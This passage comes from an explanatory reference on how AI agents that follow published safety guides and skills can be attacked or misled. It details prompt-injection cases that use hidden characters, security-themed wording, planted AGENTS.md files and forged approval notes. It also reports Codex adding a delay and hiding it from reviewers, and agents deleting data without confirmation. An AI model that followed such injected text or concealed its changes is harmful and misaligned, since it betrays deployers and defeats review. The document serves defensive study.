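The team then changed the wording while keeping the harmful instruction the same. It translated some skills into Spanish and Japanese, and used an automated search to find other ways to present the instruction, such as making it look like part of the skill's configuration. The original wording succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 55.8% of 43 cases, and at least one version succeeded in 81.4%. The team had selected these cases because they were especially vulnerable to the new wordings, so 81.4% should not be taken as an estimate for skills in general. But an attacker can run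 the same kind of search before publishing a skill, in which case a test with one fixed wording will underestimate the danger.

Written safety advice gave Sonnet 4.5 only modest protection. A 48-rule security policy in its system prompt reduced the attack success rate from 36.0% to 26.6%. A warning that named the exact attack in each case, which no real deployer could write in advance, reduced it to 23.0%. Having a second instance of Sonnet 4.5 clean the skills before the agent read them worked better, with success rates of 7.2% or 12.9% depending on when it cleaned them. The 26.6% result should concern publishers of security guides, since a policy in the system prompt is much like the protection that AgentRisk's sample code would provide.

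### Contributors to somebody else's guidance

An attacker who contributes to a trusted guide can exploit its publisher's reputation. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), written for Pillar Security, describes an early demonstration called the Rules File Backdoor. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reads instruction files called rules, which developers share in public collections. Pillar wrote a rules file that looked like harmless advice on building web pages but also contained an instruction in characters that a model can read and a person can't see. The hidden instruction presented a script from a site the attacker controlled as a security requirement. When the testers asked Cursor for a simple web page, it added the script without mentioning it.

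The invisible characters also didn't show on the GitHub page where maintainers review a pull request, a proposed change to a shared project. Cursor and GitHub both replied that users were responsible for what they accepted, but on 1 May 2025 GitHub began to display a warning on files with hidden characters. The warning makes hidden instructions harder to use on GitHub, but it doesn't help with visible ones. Karliner shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

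In March 2026, Mickey Shmueli tested an attack that used visible text on Context Hub, a service launched by the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng that supplies coding agents with current documentation. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests. Shmueli wrote altered pages for two payment services, and each page named a fake software package. If an attacker had registered that name, an agent that followed the page would have added the attacker's code to the user's project.

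The Daily Perspective's *New AI Documentation Service Exposes Coders to Poisoning Attack* (2026), an AI-written retelling of a report in The Register, says that Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, added the package in all 40 runs without a warning. The mid-sized Sonnet caught the attack in 48% of its runs but still added the package in more than half. Opus, the largest, gave a warning in 75% of its runs.

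Shmueli never submitted his pages to Context Hub, so he didn't test whether its maintainers would have rejected them. He argued that the maintainers merged documentation quickly and gave security little attention. They had merged 58 of 97 closed pull requests, but most of the 58 may have been good, so that number alone is weak evidence of how well they reviewed submissions.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) gives this kind of attack a precise form. A coding agent A turns its whole input into code Y:

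Y = A(s, q, C, r)

Here s is the system prompt, q the user's request, C any other context and r the rule file. The attacker changes only r, and succeeds if Y uses the attacker's package instead of a legitimate one, even when the system prompt, the request and the project's files are all sound. The altered file also has to read naturally enough to escape notice.

Hidden attacks on GitHub projects are rare so far. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues (reports of bugs or requests), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in more than two million README files. More than half of the 43 targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review changes or run tests. One, from July 2026, was in an ordinary-looking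 bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. The hidden text, disguised as an integrity check, was an instruction for the project's agent to run a command that would have exposed an access token.

These counts cover only hidden text, so they would not include an AGENTS.md file with a visible harmful instruction, like the ones JFrog reportedly found.

Nakibly and Babo also found a weakness in the hidden notes that projects write to coordinate their own agents. These notes made up two thirds of the hidden texts in issues, pull requests and comments. Forty-seven of them, across 10 projects, recorded that somebody had approved a change or bypassed a check. Anyone who can comment can post a note in the same format, so an agent that doesn't check who wrote it could accept a stranger's approval as the project's own.

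### A service that forwards the text

Instructions could reach agents through Context7, a documentation server run by the company Upstash, without a maintainer even having to accept a change. Context7 provides coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code with current manuals for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports more than 8 million downloads of Context7. Its "Custom Rules" feature let a library's maintainer add instructions on how AI assistants should use the documentation. Context7 passed these rules to agents unchanged.

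Researchers at Noma Labs found that this let an attacker reach agents, and they named the flaw ContextCrush. The attacker could register a library with a GitHub account, write harmful rules for it, and wait for a developer's agent to ask about the library. The agent would then receive the rules along with the real documentation, from a server its user had already approved. In Noma's demonstration, the agent looked for files containing passwords and keys, sent their contents to the attacker, and deleted local files in a supposed cleanup. The researchers also warned that attackers can manipulate the popularity rankings and trust scores that make a library look reputable.

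Noma disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that filters the rules and adds other safeguards. It is unclear what the filter removes. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Six months later, on 18 August, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry on the flaw, *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), which lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. Infosecurity Magazine had called the flaw critical, but the entry gives it a medium score of 6.4 out of 10, assigned by the security company VulnCheck. The detailed rating records no harm to Context7 itself but high potential harm to the systems connected to it, which include the agent and its files. A deployer who looks only at the overall score could therefore underestimate the flaw. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2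 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* classes the weakness as a failure to neutralise input before it reaches a language model.

### Files that appear on the agent's machine

Most software projects include libraries that other people wrote, and a malicious library can write guidance for an agent. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team built a library that behaved normally unless it detected Codex, in which case it wrote an AGENTS.md file. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program. Codex ran the library while building the program, then found the new file and followed it. It added a five-minute delay to the program and didn't mention the delay in its description of the change. It also added a comment that led the AI model summarising the change for reviewers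 to omit the delay.

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment but said that agents add a new dimension to the risk.

OpenAI is right that a library that can write AGENTS.md can already run code in the project. Such a library could have inserted the delay itself. The delay also appeared in the line-by-line comparison that reviewers see, so a careful reviewer could have caught it either way.

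But the agent gave the attacker a believable explanation for the delay, which the library alone did not. If the library had changed the program directly, the developer might have wondered where the delay came from. Instead, Codex submitted the delay as part of the work she had requested, and its description mentioned only the greeting.

The file can also remain after the library is removed. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) points out that the file stays in the folder until somebody notices it and rarely gets as much scrutiny as other configuration files. This is a bigger problem on a developer's own computer than in NVIDIA's test, where Codex worked in a new, isolated environment.

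Criminals have also found agents useful on machines where they could already run code. *The s1ngularity attack* (Okta, 2025) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious packages used AI agents already installed on victims' machines to help steal credentials. OpenAI's answer was reasonable for the test NVIDIA sent, but a weak reason to leave instruction files unprotected.

An attacker may not need to compromise a dependency. David (2026) writes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that on 22 October 2026 the company Forever Security reported a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package, and Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran. The company couldn't determine how the file got there. One possible route is a website, which can save a file to that folder without the user's approval.

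Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports tests by Forever. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. When the testers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it followed the file in more than 90% of attempts, changing its own settings before installing the package. Claude Code followed a different file, written for it by the researchers, about 50% of the time. Forever sells protection against such attacks, and nobody appears to have repeated its tests independently.

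### Results on newer models

Forever's rates are far above those in some other tests of recent agents. When Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks from GitHub against five models, one small, fast model complied with 19% of them and the other four with none. No attack worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports results between these extremes. The harmful instructions it placed in emails, files and web pages succeeded in 7 of 30 cases on Codex and 5 of 30 on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

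The attacks probably account for much of the difference. People who plant text in a public bug report usually can't see how the project's agent reacts, whereas researchers can revise an attack until it works. Forever also found that Codex refused a short request to install the package but accepted it when it appeared in a long, mundane document.

A more technical attack still works on stronger models. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) tested text in a tool result that imitates the boundaries between roles, so that the model treats it as a user message. In one setup, Claude Opus 5 carried out the attacker's task 83.6% as often as when a real user asked for it, and GPT 5.4 did so 82.6% as often. An attacker doesn't need this forgery when the user tells the agent to apply a guide, so a newer model's ability to recognise crude attacks may protect that user less.

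### Why safety guidance is a good disguise

Security guides, unlike cooking websites, often include legitimate instructions for an agent to inspect password files. SlowMist's guide calls for the agent to tighten file permissions and run nightly audits, and Moltbook's skill file has a rule in capital letters about its key. Readers expect such texts to contain orders, mention credentials and require changes to settings, so a malicious instruction with the same features doesn't stand out. For example, the same checklist could include a sound instruction to check who can read a password file and a malicious one to steal the file by sending it to an outside "auditor".

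Attackers already use this language. The bug report to Gemini CLI was disguised as an integrity check, and Pillar's hidden text described a malicious script as a security requirement. Forever's file for Claude Code included instructions for a small settings change that would send the agent's traffic to the attacker's server, which the file described as a company gateway.

The resemblance also causes false alarms, and a deployer who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a real one. Nakibly and Babo first tried searching a month of GitHub text for typical attack phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, and 116 of them were harmless. The harmless ones included 29 vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks and 12 tests of software meant to catch attacks. Workloft's scanner wrongly flagged 3 of the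 company's 116 instruction and script files, and all three were its own security scripts.

Sounding official doesn't always help an attack, though. In the README experiments, instructions presented as company policy worked less well than direct commands. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a coding task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 treated several attacks that claimed authority as manipulation or removed their harmful parts. An attack that claimed no authority and looked like ordinary notes on the code then succeeded. These results suggest that an attack works best when it resembles the text around it, which in a safety guide is largely orders about security. None of these experiments placed the same instruction in both a safety guide and an ordinary manual, so nobody has measured how much more effective the safety guide makes it.

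An attack on the settings may need no disguise. Suppose an attacker changes the approval threshold in the invoice firm's guide from $100 to $10,000. The edited sentence mentions no password, server or download. A week after the agent applies the new threshold, a false invoice for $9,500 arrives, and the agent pays it without asking the owner. The guide doesn't mention the invoice, and the invoice contains no instructions to the agent, so a scanner that checks each document separately could pass both.

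## Guidance that is out of date or wrong

The invoice firm can end up with a bad payment limit even if nobody has attacked its guide. The payment software may have changed since the author wrote the guide, so the setting it names no longer does anything. Fraudsters may have changed their methods, for instance by sending many $95 invoices once they learn that firms check everything above $100. The author may have been mistaken from the start. Or the author may have given up the guide's web address, and its new owner publishes something else there. A scanner built to catch malicious instructions won't detect that an honest guide is old or mistaken.

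### When the software changes

Guidance is stale if it was right when written but no longer fits. Most evidence about stale guidance comes from instruction files in software projects, because researchers can compare these files with the code they describe. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files of 3,346 open-source projects. After reviewing samples by hand, they estimated that 2.2% of the mentions were real errors.

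They also followed 44,732 mentions that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. Of these, 1,151 (2.6%) went stale because someone removed or moved the file. By the end of the study, developers had fixed 61% of the stale mentions, mostly in the same change that moved the file. The other 39% were still wrong a median of 59 days after the move.

The 2.6% figure may be too low for outside guidance. A developer who moves a folder can see the instruction file next to it, but the publisher of a security guide doesn't know that the invoice firm has updated its payment software.

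An earlier estimate is much higher, but it counts projects. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, found at least one stale reference in 82 of 356 projects (23.0%), though stale references made up only 1.27% of all the references they could verify. One of them inspected 50 of the flagged references and found that 32 were actually stale, so they treat the 23.0% as a sign that such checks are feasible rather than as a precise rate.

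Sources disagree about how often developers edit AI instruction files. A study of 441 company repositories, cited in Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), found that 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first version. *Agent READMEs* (2025) reports that developers modified 59% to 67% of instruction files more than once. The difference may come from the kinds of projects sampled. An unedited file isn't necessarily wrong. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) examined 367 instruction files and found that those left unedited through more code changes did not contain more broken references. A deployer who judges a guide only by its date will discard some good advice and follow some that is wrong.

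Agents tend to follow stale instructions even when they notice a conflict with the existing code. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. They had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote the existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

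Xu and Wu blame the instruction hierarchy, because the model receives the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. They added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation and that the agent should report any conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, and all tests passed.

The sentence works well when the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. It could do harm if applied to safety guidance, because people often adopt such guidance to replace bad settings. If the invoice firm's threshold is $10,000 and a sound guide recommends $100, an agent following the same principle would keep the $10,000. The instruction to report conflicts, also in that sentence, carries no such risk.

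Stale instructions can also fail without anyone noticing. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three stale lines from active projects. They had two models fix bugs with each line left stale, corrected or removed, in 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, and agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. Another line, which described how to add a component, led agents to the old location in about two thirds of runs. The third named a location the tasks never required, and no agent went there.

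The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so measuring only success would have missed the stale lines. The outdated test command added roughly two tool calls to each Claude Sonnet 5.5 run, about a third more than the right command required. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the repair tested nothing. The agents typically passed the output through a small program that shortens it, and the harness reported success because that program succeeded. They worked around the problem within a few steps, but none of them corrected the instruction file, so the next session would start with the same bad line.

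A safety check that tests nothing could do more harm than two extra tool calls. Suppose the invoice firm's agent follows a guide and searches the payment log every night for duplicate payments, but an update moves the log. The agent then searches the old, empty log and reports no duplicates. Later tests may reveal this kind of mistake in a coding project, but the invoice firm's owner would probably find out when her bank balance was lower than expected.

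### When the threat changes

Comparing the guide with the files on the deployer's machine can reveal that the software has changed, for example if a folder is missing. It won't reveal a change in the threat if that change left no trace on the machine.

Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker who registers one of the invented names can get malicious code installed. An earlier study by Spracklen found that models invented packages more often for JavaScript than for Python. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found the reverse for every 2026 model it tested, with the rate for Python 2.34 to 3.47 percentage points higher. A guide based on the earlier study might sensibly have told agents to take most care with JavaScript packages, but an agent that follows it today would concentrate on the language where invented packages are now less common.

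The models still invented package names at rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. Even the model with the lowest rate produced 605 different false names over 39,969 prompts. The advice to check that a package is real therefore still holds, but the advice about where to check most carefully is out of date. Guides could stay useful longer if they separated general rules from claims about current attacks.

A guide written in response to the Rules File Backdoor could become outdated in a similar way if its only advice were to search for invisible characters. Nobody appears to have measured how quickly security guides for agents become outdated as attacks change, so there is no good basis yet for saying how often deployers should replace them.

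### Advice that was wrong from the start

Some guidance never matched the system it describes. Ghimire and Damian also checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts or outside libraries. The code already broke 33 of them (18%) on the day they were written. This is probably an underestimate, since 5 of 40 rules that passed the automatic check had a violation it missed.

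Many of these rules seem to describe what the team wanted rather than what it had. One project's file forbids a certain library in business code, although 107 places in the code import it. A colleague could explain that the team is phasing the library out, but an agent sees only the rule and 107 counterexamples, which the file usually doesn't explain. The sentence "all payments above $100 require approval" would be ambiguous in the same way in a safety guide. An agent could read it as an instruction to set the limit, or as a description of how the payment software already works, in which case it would change nothing.

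Guides can also contradict the deployer's own files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting instructions among six common faults of instruction files, and cites Anthropic's warning that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. If the firm's file sets a $100 limit and a newly saved guide sets a $500 one, the limit the agent follows could differ from one session to the next.

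A mistake can spread widely when people copy skills without checking them. Eriksen, in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced the spread of react-codeshift, a JavaScript package that didn't exist. The name looks like a mix of two real package names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. It first appeared on 17 October 2025, when a project on GitHub added 47 skills written by a language model, apparently without human review. At least two of the skills included instructions to download and run the package. By January 2026, the name was in 237 repositories. About 100 were direct copies of the original project, one user had put the name into more than 30 of their own projects, and someone had translated the instructions into Japanese.

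Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads at first, which he attributes to automatic copying and security scans, and then between one and four a day. He thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skills. This is plausible but unproven, because download counts don't show who downloaded the package and his chart covers only five days after the first. An attacker could have registered the name just as easily, and every copy of the skill, though written in good faith, would then have pointed to malicious code.

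An agent can also invent the name of the guidance it recommends. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examines how agents recommend nonexistent skills, using 15,000 prompts and 12 configurations, and describes how an attacker could register those names in advance. If the invoice firm's owner asked her agent to find a good security skill, the agent might name one that didn't exist, and a stranger could later publish one under that name.

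### Addresses that change hands

A guide may be sound and its address correct when a deployer first uses it, but someone else may later take over the address. The agent still fetches from the same address, so nothing in its settings has changed.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, looked for this problem among 238,180 skills. Two of the marketplaces they studied, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, link to the skill author's GitHub project rather than storing a copy. When an author renames their GitHub account, the old name can become available. GitHub blocks reuse of a project's name only if the project had enough downloads before the change. A stranger could therefore take over a less popular project's old address and publish a different skill there.

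The researchers found seven such projects, and 121 skills in the marketplaces pointed to them. The skills listed on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads and a maximum of 2,032. To test whether GitHub would allow a takeover, the researchers registered the old account names and began to create the projects, but did not finish. They then kept the names so that nobody else could use them. The 121 skills are a very small share of the total, but there may be more, because the team tested only projects with at least five stars. ClawHub avoids this kind of takeover by storing the skills itself.

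Abandoned storage has caused the same problem on a larger scale in ordinary software. Companies often publish files from a "bucket", a named storage area in Amazon's cloud. Once a company deletes its bucket, another customer can register the name. According to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*, the security company watchTowr took over about 150 buckets that companies, governments and software projects had abandoned. The buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. TechTarget lists software updates and configuration for VPN servers (which control remote access to a network) among the files requested. Machines were therefore requesting security settings from storage that a stranger controlled, as an agent would if its guide's publisher had abandoned the guide's web address.

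watchTowr didn't send any malicious files, so the requests don't show how many machines would have accepted one. But they show that software keeps sending requests long after a publisher has stopped responding. The same could happen with the SAFEGUARD.md domain, which is for sale.

### How often to fetch

Fetching guidance more often gets corrections to an agent sooner, which seems to help with most of these failures, but it also gives an attacker more chances to reach the agent. A small model, created for this reference and not based on measured data, illustrates the trade-off.

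Suppose every agent fetches a guide once every T hours, and an attacker replaces the guide for D hours before the publisher restores it. Each agent applies whatever it fetches at once, and the agents' timetables are unrelated to each other and to the attack. An agent's next fetch is then equally likely to come at any moment in the T hours after the attack begins. The agent receives the poisoned version if that fetch comes within the first D hours:

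share of agents exposed = min(1, D/T)

An agent likewise picks up a correction between zero and T hours after the publisher posts it, so the average delay is T/2. The table covers a poisoned page that stays up for one hour, and includes the two intervals given in Moltbook's listings, 30 minutes and four hours.

| Agent fetches every | Agents exposed | Average delay of a correction | Time an exposed agent keeps the poisoned text |
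|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100% | 15 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 100% | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 25% | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 hours | about 4% | 12 hours | 24 hours |

An agent that fetches every four hours is less likely to get the poisoned text, but if it does, it keeps that text for four hours. Across all agents, the average time spent using the poisoned text is one hour in every row. In general, this average is D, whatever the fetch interval.

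The right interval between fetches therefore depends on how the harm happens. If the poisoned guide makes an agent send out a password, the damage is done in seconds, so slow fetching helps by exposing fewer agents. If the guide raises the invoice firm's approval threshold, the loss grows for as long as the bad threshold stays in force, and slow fetching only concentrates the same total loss on fewer firms. Quick fetching is better in that case because it also brings corrections sooner.

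Two of the assumptions are optimistic. An agent that has copied a bad rule from the poisoned guide into AGENTS.md may keep it even after fetching the restored guide, contrary to the assumption behind the last column. The timetables may also not be independent. If most firms start their agents at nine in the morning, an attacker who controls the page for ten minutes then could reach most of them.

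### Waiting before new guidance applies

A deployer can fetch often and still avoid many poisoned versions by adding a waiting period. The harness downloads a new version, holds it for H hours, then checks the page again and applies the version only if the publisher hasn't withdrawn it. Without the second check, the harness would still apply the poisoned version, but H hours later.

In the model, no agent applies a poisoned version that disappears within H hours. If it stays up longer, the agents exposed are those that fetched it early enough for the wait to run out before the publisher restored the page:

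share of agents exposed = min(1, (D − H)/T), for D greater than H

Every correction now takes H + T/2 hours on average to reach an agent. With a wait of 24 hours, the one-hour attack reaches no agents. A correction takes an average of 26 hours to reach an agent that fetches every four hours, and 24 hours and 15 minutes to reach one that fetches every half hour, so the fetch interval makes little difference. The deployer has to decide how long to leave known mistakes in place in order to avoid short attacks.

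That decision needs an estimate of how long poisoned guidance stays up, and there is little evidence on this. Li, Wu and colleagues cite a case in which hosting platforms removed malicious skills within twelve hours of a security company's notification. The skills had been up for some time before that, so the twelve hours are only the last part of D. Copies also remained on mirror sites, and an agent that fetched from one of those could have waited a week without benefit. The flaw in Context7 took five days to fix after disclosure, so a one-day wait would not have outlasted an attack that continued until the fix.

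Waiting also works only if somebody notices the problem in the meantime. A firm that waits can learn from problems at firms that don't. But if every firm waits for the same 24 hours, no agent applies the new version during that time, so no harm occurs that would reveal the problem. People or scanners then have to find it by examining the text before it takes effect, and honest mistakes may be hard to recognise because a wrong number, such as a mistaken threshold of $10,000, can look like a correct one.

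### When many agents share a source

Suppose 1,000 firms each follow a guide, and any guide has a 1% chance of recommending a dangerous threshold. If the guides come from 1,000 independent authors, about ten firms will have the bad threshold, and almost never more than 25. If all the firms use one guide, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all do. The average is ten firms either way, but with a shared guide, all 1,000 could fail on the same day. A shared guide also helps criminals, because once they find an amount that gets through, they can send the same false invoice to every firm.

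An advantage of a shared source is that one correction reaches everybody. Correcting the original skill would not have changed the 237 repositories that mentioned react-codeshift, because they had copied the mistake and were no longer connected to its source.

Ordinary software has already had a failure of this kind, in CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon. Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each customer's machines. The sensor regularly receives "Rapid Response Content", data about new attack techniques that changes what it looks for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this content as configuration data, not code. AgentRisk offers agents something similar, a stream of lessons about threats that changes how a running program behaves without a new version of the program.

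On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty content update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, so D in the model was 1.3 hours. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet received the update, but it didn't repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July.

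No attacker caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the specification for this type of content listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no trouble while updates accepted any value in the 21st field, but one of the new updates required a particular value there. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing field. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the update because it compared the content with the 21-field specification and not with the sensor itself.

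Customers could keep their sensors one or two versions behind the latest release, which protected them against some bad updates but not this one, because content updates went out separately. A deployer who holds an agent at a tested version but lets it fetch the newest guide is likewise unprotected against errors in that guide.

CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing content updates in stages. Each update goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a pause after each step to collect data. If problems appear, the company can withdraw the update before it reaches everyone. Customers can also choose when and where to install content updates and subscribe to notes on their contents. Staged release avoids the problem with making everyone wait, because a few machines install the update early and the rest benefit from the result. A guide on an ordinary web page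 isn't released in stages, because every agent that requests it receives the same text.

Publishers of agent guidance could release updates in stages fairly easily, by offering a new version to 1% of agents first, but they would find it harder to detect a fault. A crashed computer stops reporting to CrowdStrike, so a small test group would have revealed the fault in its update within minutes. An invoice agent with a mistaken $10,000 approval threshold keeps running and reports no problems. To notice the mistake, the publisher would need a measure such as the share of payments made without approval before and after the update, and firms would have to be willing to share that data with an outsider.

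## How the agent turns written guidance into settings

Even when a guide is current and its publisher is honest, the invoice firm can end up with a bad threshold because the agent has to interpret the guide. For example, if the guide's advice is to "require approval for large payments" and it gives no figure, the agent has to choose one for the payment software. The agent also decides which advice applies to the firm, resolves conflicts, writes the settings and reports what it did. It can make a mistake at any of these steps without contradicting the guide.

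### From "large payments" to a number

A long guide covers many kinds of firm, so the agent has to find the parts that apply to its own. If it misses a recommendation, the old setting stays in place and no error message appears. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested how many of the rules identified by security engineers several models could find in the design documents of two business applications, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security operations centre. OpenAI's o1 did best, finding 53.3% of the HR rules and 19.4% of the security ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 4.4% and 2.8%. A current agent with a well-organised guide would probably miss fewer, because these models are old and a checklist is easier to search than a design document.

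The advice may also conflict with the agent's other instructions. The owner might have told the agent to pay suppliers on the day their invoices arrive, which is hard if a person has to approve large payments. The agent could ask for approval early in the day, or it could decide that speed matters more and set the approval threshold so high that it seldom has to ask.

The agent then has to choose the value. Suppose a firm with $40,000 in the bank receives ten genuine invoices in a month, for $45, $60, $80, $95, $140, $220, $380, $650, $900 and $2,400, and a false one for $9,500. The table shows four ways to read "large" using these figures.

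| Reading of "large" | Threshold | Genuine invoices held | False invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above an example figure elsewhere in the guide | $100 | 6 of 10 | Held |
| Above the firm's average genuine invoice | $497 | 3 of 10 | Held |
| Above 5% of the bank balance | $2,000 | 1 of 10 | Held |
| Large for a big company | $10,000 | 0 of 10 | Paid |

The guide's sentence fits all four. The owner would probably prefer the third, since it stops the fraud and needs her approval only once a month, but an agent can't know this unless it asks her.

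Under the second reading, the limit could also rise without anyone deciding to raise it if the agent recalculates the average every month. Suppose the false invoice never came, but the owner approved a genuine $9,500 bill for machinery. The average of the eleven invoices would be about $1,315, so the next month, bills for $650 and $900 would go out without her approval.

"Payment" and "approval" are ambiguous too. A limit on each invoice doesn't stop a fraudster who sends fifty invoices for $95 each, but a limit on the day's total might. "Approval" could mean a reply from the owner or, on a loose reading, from another AI agent.

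The software may not have an option that matches the written guidance. Codex, for example, has separate options for its sandbox and its approvals. A March 2026 copy of OpenAI's documentation lists a combination of a read-only sandbox and the approval option "never". With these settings, Codex never asks for permission, but it can only read files. An agent following the advice "always require approval" might reject this combination as reckless, although it prevents Codex from changing anything. Another agent might copy the "never" without the read-only sandbox, which would be much more dangerous.

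Finally, the agent reports to the owner. A report such as "I have turned on approval for large payments" would be true for every row of the table. The owner could spot the $10,000 threshold if the report included the old value, the new value and the sentence in the guide that led to the change. The agent may also leave a change out of its report, as Codex did with the five-minute delay in NVIDIA's test.

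### Ordinary configurations that lead to harm

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *CONTRA*, searched for cases where agents misread ordinary instructions in a harmful way, with no attacker involved. They modelled their agent on OpenClaw, which stores its personality, memory, notes on the user and periodic tasks in text files that anyone with access can edit. They took the 473 most downloaded skills on ClawHub and had a model propose harmful actions for each, such as deleting a team's messages. Dropping the mild ones left 1,590.

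For each action, the software searched for edits to the agent's files that would make the agent take the action unasked. The edits were not allowed to request the action directly, hide instructions or use other manipulative tactics. The software ran the edited agent with simulated tools, had a model score the result, and used the scores to choose further edits. It tried up to 125 configurations before giving up.

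The search succeeded for 39.2% of the actions, and at least once for 75.1% of the skills. It usually had to change two or three files, and changing a single file succeeded only 8.3% of the time. In one case, it added a principle of "digital hygiene" to the agent's personality file and a recurring clean-up of Slack, a workplace messaging service, to the task list. The principle presented deletion as part of the agent's job and discouraged asking for confirmation. Either edit could appear in a guide to keeping a workspace tidy, but with both in place, the agent deleted messages in bulk.

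Nöther and colleagues had a model check whether the successful configurations looked harmless, and it rated 91.8% of them benign. A careful owner would probably rate fewer of them benign. The model checked for direct requests and manipulative tactics, so it could pass a sentence that discourages the agent from asking for confirmation, which an owner might well question.

Some of the failures involved steps like those an agent takes when it applies a guide. The agents sometimes interpreted an ambiguous instruction in the most extreme way and acted without checking, for example by deleting many files the user hadn't mentioned. When a user's instruction conflicted with a safety procedure in a skill or tool, they often followed the user without pointing out the conflict. In one case, an agent retrieved a tool description that contained a warning against a command and a safer alternative, then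 ran the unsafe command anyway. Sound guidance therefore doesn't protect a deployer if the agent ignores it when it interferes with the task.

Scheduled work made harmful actions more likely. In 68.7% of the successes, the search had changed the list of periodic tasks, and agents working from that list were reluctant to contact the user. An invoice agent might be less likely to ask what "large" means if it reads its guide during a nightly update than if it does so while the owner is at her desk, though nobody has tested this.

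These rates come from a deliberate search for failures, so they don't measure how often an ordinary configuration causes harm. The main model was Gemma4-31b, an open-weight model from Google. Four other open-weight models, tested on 25 skills, had success rates between 32.5% and 75.3%. Nöther and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models. Commerce skills, the category closest to paying invoices, were among the safest.

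On a subset of 100 skills, the search succeeded for 38.2% of the actions, compared with 7.8% for prompt injection and 1.3% for direct harmful requests. Nöther and colleagues conclude that misconfiguration is a substantially greater risk than an outside attacker. The comparison doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because the search revised its configurations after each failure, while the researchers describe no similar revision of the injected text. It does show that agents that refuse an openly harmful request can still take the same action because of their configuration.

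### Whether written guidance helps

The evidence on instruction files is mixed, and little of it concerns safety. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) cites an ETH Zurich study that tested AGENTS.md files on real Python programming tasks. The files tended to lower the agents' success rate and raised the cost of running the model by over 20%. The study didn't isolate which features of the files were responsible.

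This is a reason to keep guidance short, but it isn't much evidence against safety guidance. A safety rule often makes an agent stop or ask, which can lower its success rate even when the rule works as intended. An invoice agent that held the false $9,500 invoice would have completed fewer payments than one that paid it.

McMillan tested whether the layout of instruction files affects how well an agent follows them. The main instruction was for Claude Code to begin every function (a named block of code) it wrote or changed with a short comment, supposedly for an internal audit system. Software checked each function for the comment. Without the instruction, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so any comment in the other runs came from the instruction.

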